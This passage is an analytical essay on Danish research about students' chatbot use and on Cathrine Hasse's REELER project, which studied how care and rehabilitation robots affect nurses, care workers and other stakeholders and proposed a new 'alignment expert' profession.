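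Many students also used ChatPDF, which generated a summary of an uploaded text and three questions about it. A short Danish summary could encourage students who were not used to academic English to start reading. At busy times, however, some used summaries to prepare with less work, and filed the summaries with their own notes.

Their teachers also sent out questions to guide the reading. Susanne said that these asked her to notice how an author used a concept, whereas the chatbot's questions were about facts she could look up in the text. Henriette added that the teachers connected the text to other texts. A doctoral student who taught on the programme had tried to get ChatGPT to write such questions, but they did not match what she wanted students to get out of the text. Bruun and colleagues take this as a sign that writing the questions is not a routine task a machine could relieve teachers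 of. In their view, teachers work out what they want from a lesson by writing the questions, an argument that would hold even if a chatbot could write excellent ones.

They make the same argument about students' notes. Taking notes is valuable, they write, mainly because a person has to understand something to put it into words, so a student who saves a chatbot's summary has a record of the text but hasn't had to understand it. This is plausible, but the study did not measure what anyone learned. The researchers also judged the students who took part to be among the more active and engaged in a year group of about 60. These students were talking to their own teachers at a time when the rules on chatbots were new and unclear. The researchers promised pseudonyms and said that the study was not about cheating, but the students who relied most heavily on summaries may still have chosen not to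 take part.

One student had given ChatGPT the official learning goals for a course to make sure her assignment met them. Bruun and colleagues hold the university partly responsible, since detailed lists of required skills can also be used as instructions for generating a text. They conclude that a written assignment alone can no longer show what a student has understood, and they want students to discuss their written work in an oral exam. Such exams were standard in Danish humanities degrees until some programmes dropped them to save money.

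## What does Hasse conclude about how robots should be designed and introduced?

Hasse argues that Denmark buys devices for its public services without investing enough in knowledge of how they change people's work. In 2011 she told Holm-Pedersen that investing in technology would not by itself make Denmark the world's most innovative welfare state. She defined innovation as creating something new that has value, and wanted people to ask who would value it and in what situations. By this standard, an interactive whiteboard is an innovation only if it helps teachers teach better. She said few teachers had learned how to use one to reach their teaching goals.

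She also called technology fantastic, but she objected to who directs it. She wanted nurses, teachers and care workers to define the problems from their everyday experience, and technicians to look for the solutions.

Eight years later, she made a similar complaint about care homes in an interview with Weirsøe (2019), *Robotter kommer til kort i omsorgsarbejde*, where she described care staff as test subjects. She said robots gave them new tasks that required training in technological literacy, which Denmark was not offering them. Technucation had designed its TEKU model for nurses and teachers, but assistants with shorter training do much of the work in Danish care homes.

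### Can robots replace people?

Hasse also told Weirsøe that "robots cannot replace people in social relations, and they never will." She said robots can take over parts of a job, but that things go wrong where the relationship matters. Finn Olesen, a philosopher of technology at Aarhus University, made a similar but broader claim in *Er robotten blevet en belastning for mennesket?* (Mehlsen, 2017). He told Mehlsen there was plenty of evidence that technologies cannot replace people, and that health services should treat robots as a supplement.

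In Mehlsen's article, Hasse said that robots do not replace people but turn their work into something else, though she also gave the human receptionist as an example of a job that is disappearing. She and Olesen both thought robots should take over some work, such as spray painting with toxic paint. Hasse had seen a robot replace a cucumber picker, whose job had meant lying strapped under a machine.

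Her evidence about relationships comes largely from the robot seal Paro. One old man was furious when staff gave him the seal, because he felt that handing him a soft toy was condescending. Some people with dementia think the seal is alive and may believe it has died when the battery runs out. But Hasse also told Weirsøe that the seal works for some older people. Her fieldwork supports the claim that, for many residents, a robot is a poor substitute. It can't support "never", which is a forecast about machines that nobody had built. She may have meant something closer to a moral claim, that a held hand is worth something because a person chose to hold it. Observing Paro doesn't establish that claim, though a better robot wouldn't refute it.

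Hasse accepts that care homes need help. She told Weirsøe that there are too few care workers to manage the job alone and that the shortage will get worse.

### REELER

From January 2017 to December 2019, Hasse led REELER (Responsible Ethical Learning with Robotics), an EU-funded project that studied robots during their design. Aarhus University's partners were De Montfort University in Britain, the University of Hohenheim in Germany and Ab.Acus, an Italian company. The team included anthropologists, economists and engineers. Hasse told Mehlsen that, as far as she knew, they were the first humanities researchers to lead a project in the EU's robotics department.

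The researchers studied 11 types of robot in 13 European countries and held 160 interviews, according to *Periodic Reporting for period 2*, the project's final report in CORDIS, the EU's research database. REELER's *Policy Recommendations for Responsible Robotics*, slides from December 2019, gives the number of people interviewed as 177, and neither document explains the difference.

The team chose robots that differed in country, industry, funding and closeness to people. If the same problem turned up with a hospital robot and a building-site robot, the habits of one industry were unlikely to explain it. This is a good way to find recurring problems, but 11 cases chosen for their variety can't show how common a problem is among robots in general. Jessica Sorenson, Karolina Zawieska, Hasse and six others published the results in *Perspectives on Robots* (2019).

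The REELER researchers' main finding was a gap between the people who make robots and the people who have to live with them. They describe an "inner circle" of developers, funders, regulators and industry experts, who are often also the buyers. This circle tends to design for an imagined user whose body, mental abilities and surroundings are standard. For example, Silbot's motion sensor was set for the average Korean and did not suit tall Danes. When real people do not match the imagined user, the robot creates work instead of saving it, and some people resist or even sabotage it.

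Hasse told Mehlsen that wherever she and her colleagues found a robot in Europe, someone had adapted the room to it. Designers also try to adapt the robot to the room, but people are so much more adaptable than robots that they end up making most of the changes.

Robots also look different in public from how they look in the laboratory. In 2019 Hasse visited the laboratory in Osaka where Hiroshi Ishiguro, the engineer behind the Telenoid, keeps a robot double of himself. In films the double seems to hold conversations, but Hasse describes in *Mennesketeknologi* how she operated it herself, using three screens and an ordinary games controller. The system turned her voice into a metallic male one. The engineers she met treated their robots as machines in their daily work. The people most at risk of being misled are therefore politicians and buyers, who may see only the performance. REELER's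 researchers raised this with a panel in 2019, asking whether decision-makers were making policy for an imagined world.

### Strapping a patient into a robot

Some rehabilitation robots are exoskeletons, motorised frames that can help people with spinal injuries walk again. Hasse's team looked at how companies made robots, then visited hospitals to see them in use. CORDIS's *Analysing impact of robotics on daily working life* uses exoskeletons as its example of how designers overlooked what robots would mean for nurses. The designers had thought about the patient inside the frame but overlooked the work of strapping the patient in.

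In REELER's terms, the patient is an end user. The nurse and a relative who helps with the straps are directly affected stakeholders, people who do not use the robot but must work with it and around it. Physiotherapists who lose work to the robot may never touch it, and REELER calls them distantly affected. Hasse told Mehlsen that designers built rehabilitation robots as if to replace physiotherapists, while the physiotherapists she talked to could not imagine this affecting their own jobs. They said they would welcome robots that could help them, but they loved their work.

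Hasse gives no figure for how long the strapping took, so it's hard to weigh the nurses' extra work against what the patients gained. *Redrawing boundaries*, a study of clinicians' experiences with the Lokomat, a robot that moves a patient's legs on a treadmill, found a similar trade-off. The clinicians expected longer training sessions, better results for patients and less physical strain on therapists, but preparing the robot took a lot of time and labour, and staffing was tight. Extra work is not necessarily a reason to reject a robot. A hospital might gladly accept ten minutes of strapping in return for more walking practice than a therapist could support by hand, but it needs to know about the extra time before it draws up the nurses' rota.

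### What Hasse and her colleagues propose

REELER's researchers want designers to count everyone a robot affects as a stakeholder, including people who never see it. For the exoskeleton, this would mean asking nurses and physiotherapists about their work rather than relying on a hospital manager to speak for them. Nurses' organisations are unlikely to object. When REELER presented its recommendations, Juan Jose Fernandez of the European Federation of Nurses Associations said that developers should involve nurses from the start of design. He was more hopeful about robots than Hasse often is. In his slides, he classed about two thirds of nursing tasks as indirect, such as documentation and delivering goods, and suggested that the tasks robots could take over are mostly of this kind.

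Distantly affected people are much harder to consult. Nobody knows in advance which physiotherapists will lose work, and there is no obvious limit to who else a robot might affect. A physiotherapist may also want the robot not to exist, and no design change can satisfy that. REELER's economists studied job losses separately. In the conference slides *Responsible Ethical Learning in Robotics*, Ben Vermeulen used a simulation to compare policies. He concluded that when workers are plentiful, robots increase unemployment and a robot tax slows the loss of jobs, but when workers are scarce, robots free people for other jobs and the tax prolongs the shortage. Danish elderly care looks more like the second case, so protecting jobs there could leave residents with less help.

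REELER adapted mini-publics to let affected people speak for themselves. A mini-public is usually a small panel of citizens, chosen to resemble the wider population, who discuss an issue in depth. In REELER's version, nurses, construction workers and factory workers can talk directly to decision-makers and robot developers. Hasse says that the participants explore a question together instead of answering prewritten ones. This should bring up problems like the straps, which a designer's questionnaire would probably miss. But a panel made up of people whom robots affect doesn't represent public opinion. REELER's researchers hope that mini-publics will contribute to parliamentary debate, but a panel that only gives advice can't make anyone follow it.

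In sociodrama, roboticists act out a scene as the user, for example as an elderly person in a care home. Hasse says this makes them think of issues they would otherwise have missed. But a 35-year-old engineer playing an 85-year-old resident still relies on their own imagination, so the method is better at exposing designers' assumptions than at discovering what residents need. Exposing assumptions is the purpose the team gave it in the project's original plan, CORDIS's *Responsible Ethical Learning with Robotics*. In their final report, the team concedes that such methods have limitations and are not easily accessible tools.

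These exercises are based on collaborative learning, in which makers and affected people change their understanding by working on a design together. REELER also produced games for this purpose. BuildBot, a board game, uses interview material to simulate a design process. In Brickster, an online game, players make design choices and see how stakeholders judge the result. Andreas Pyka, who led the economists, recommended that roboticists repeatedly develop, test and plan, and bring in more stakeholders over time. This seems more useful than a single consultation, because a nurse can say much more about a frame she has tried to strap onto someone than about a drawing.

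### Alignment experts

REELER's main policy recommendation is a new profession, the alignment expert, who would bring robot makers together with the people their robots affect. (The role is unrelated to the technical field of AI alignment.) An alignment expert would have a background in the social sciences or humanities and know enough about engineering and business to work with a robotics team. She would do research among both groups and could also speak for distantly affected people who are not included in the discussions. With the exoskeleton, she might follow a nurse through a shift, notice the problem with the strapping, and report it to the designers while they could still change the fastenings.

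Hasse wants this contact early in development. REELER's policy slides and final report do not specify who would employ the expert or whether she could delay or stop a design. Her influence would depend on both. A robot company that employed her could ignore her advice. A public funder could make its money conditional on her approval, which would give her power but might make engineers less open with her. A municipality could hire an expert before buying robots, which would fit Hasse's complaints about public purchasing, but the design may be finished by then.

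Having an alignment expert speak for others is also in some tension with REELER's warning about spokespersons, such as managers who speak for care recipients on the basis of their own experience. The researchers respond that the expert would rely on empirical knowledge of the people concerned. This is a real difference, provided the fieldwork is funded. It would also help if nurses and residents could correct the expert's account of them.

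### Would roboticists listen?

In *Integrative Robo-Ethics*, Fleres, Veling and colleagues (2023) conclude that roboticists lack understanding of, and trust in, what outside experts can contribute to regulation. Antonio Fleres, a philosopher, spent three months in a British laboratory and over three months in a French one, and made one-day visits to two in Italy. He gave a seminar at each laboratory about a report to the European Parliament on regulating robots, and 57 people filled in a questionnaire. Many thought policymakers knew too little about robotics to regulate it well, and one accused them of relying on science fiction.

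The seminar may have made the answers more critical, because Fleres pointed out weaknesses in the parliamentary report before handing out the questionnaire. Still, the complaint about science fiction is close to Hasse's worry that politicians make policy for imaginary robots. Some participants also wanted to work with lawyers and other specialists. The participants mainly distrusted people who regulate robots without understanding them, whereas an alignment expert would understand some engineering and help with a particular design.

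Fleres and colleagues similarly propose placing ethicists inside laboratories for long periods. This would probably earn engineers' trust, but an ethicist who spends all her time in the laboratory won't see a nurse struggling with straps. Hasse's proposal has the advantage that the expert also studies the hospital.

### Is the problem really a gap in understanding?

Maibaum, Bischof and colleagues (2021), in *A critique of robotics in health care*, give a different explanation of why robots fit care so badly. They trace care robotics to three causes:

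- EU innovation policy presents ageing as a market and robots as a way to keep people out of institutions.
- Elderly care has a long-running conflict between saving money and professional ideas of good care, which the authors trace in Germany, and robots can tip it towards one side.
- Roboticists find care attractive partly because a home is a more chaotic and therefore more interesting test for a robot than a factory.

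On this view, makers and care workers could understand each other perfectly and still end up with the wrong robot, because a funder wanted growth or a care home wanted fewer staff. An alignment expert joins a care robot project after someone has decided that care needs a robot. She can improve details such as the straps, but she will rarely be able to say that the hospital should have hired another physiotherapist instead.

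REELER partly addresses this by placing funders and regulators in the inner circle, so its researchers do not blame engineers alone. Hasse had already criticised the use of public money for robots that nobody in care had asked for. But the proposed profession mediates between makers and affected people, which leaves the funders' aims largely unchanged. Maibaum and colleagues note that more projects now involve users, though mainstream robotics still does not require it. Funders could change this by requiring grant recipients to contact care workers early, and by funding projects that might conclude that no robot is needed.

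Maibaum and colleagues also criticise the assumption that care consists of separate tasks that a machine can take over one at a time. Hasse partly shares this assumption when she says that robots can take on parts of a job. The exoskeleton shows the difficulty with this, because once designers had separated walking practice from the rest of rehabilitation, someone else had to do the strapping.

### What became of the proposals?

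In the clearest report of anyone adopting REELER's methods, Hasse says that a major German technology firm took up social drama, a method related to sociodrama. CORDIS does not name the firm, but it lists a 2019 REELER working paper by Nadine Bender about an experiment with social drama in the research department of an industrial robot company. If this is the same firm, it continued using a method the project had already tried there, which is weaker evidence of influence than adoption by a company with no connection to REELER.

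*A Roadmap for Responsible Robotics* (Araiza-Illan, Baum and colleagues, 2025), which came out of a 2023 seminar in Germany, lists REELER in a footnote with six other projects that contributed to discussion of ethics in robotics. The roadmap says robotics should consider whole societies, animals and the natural environment, which goes even further than REELER's concern for distantly affected stakeholders. The footnote doesn't show that this idea came from REELER.

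Robotics4EU, another EU project, used methods that look much like REELER's. According to CORDIS's *Ethical innovation could turn scepticism into acceptance in robotics*, it consulted 742 citizens and produced a board game in which developers and end users discuss a robot, as well as RoboCompass, a checklist that helps developers track risks. CORDIS's account does not mention REELER, and the project's coordinator, Lucas de Bont, called Robotics4EU the first project to look strictly at non-technological barriers to the spread of robots. Its purpose was to help robots spread, whereas Hasse would count it as a success if a consultation led a municipality not to buy one. Robotics4EU later proposed an EU expert group to streamline regulation. This group would work on rules for the whole field, while an alignment expert would work on the design of a single robot.
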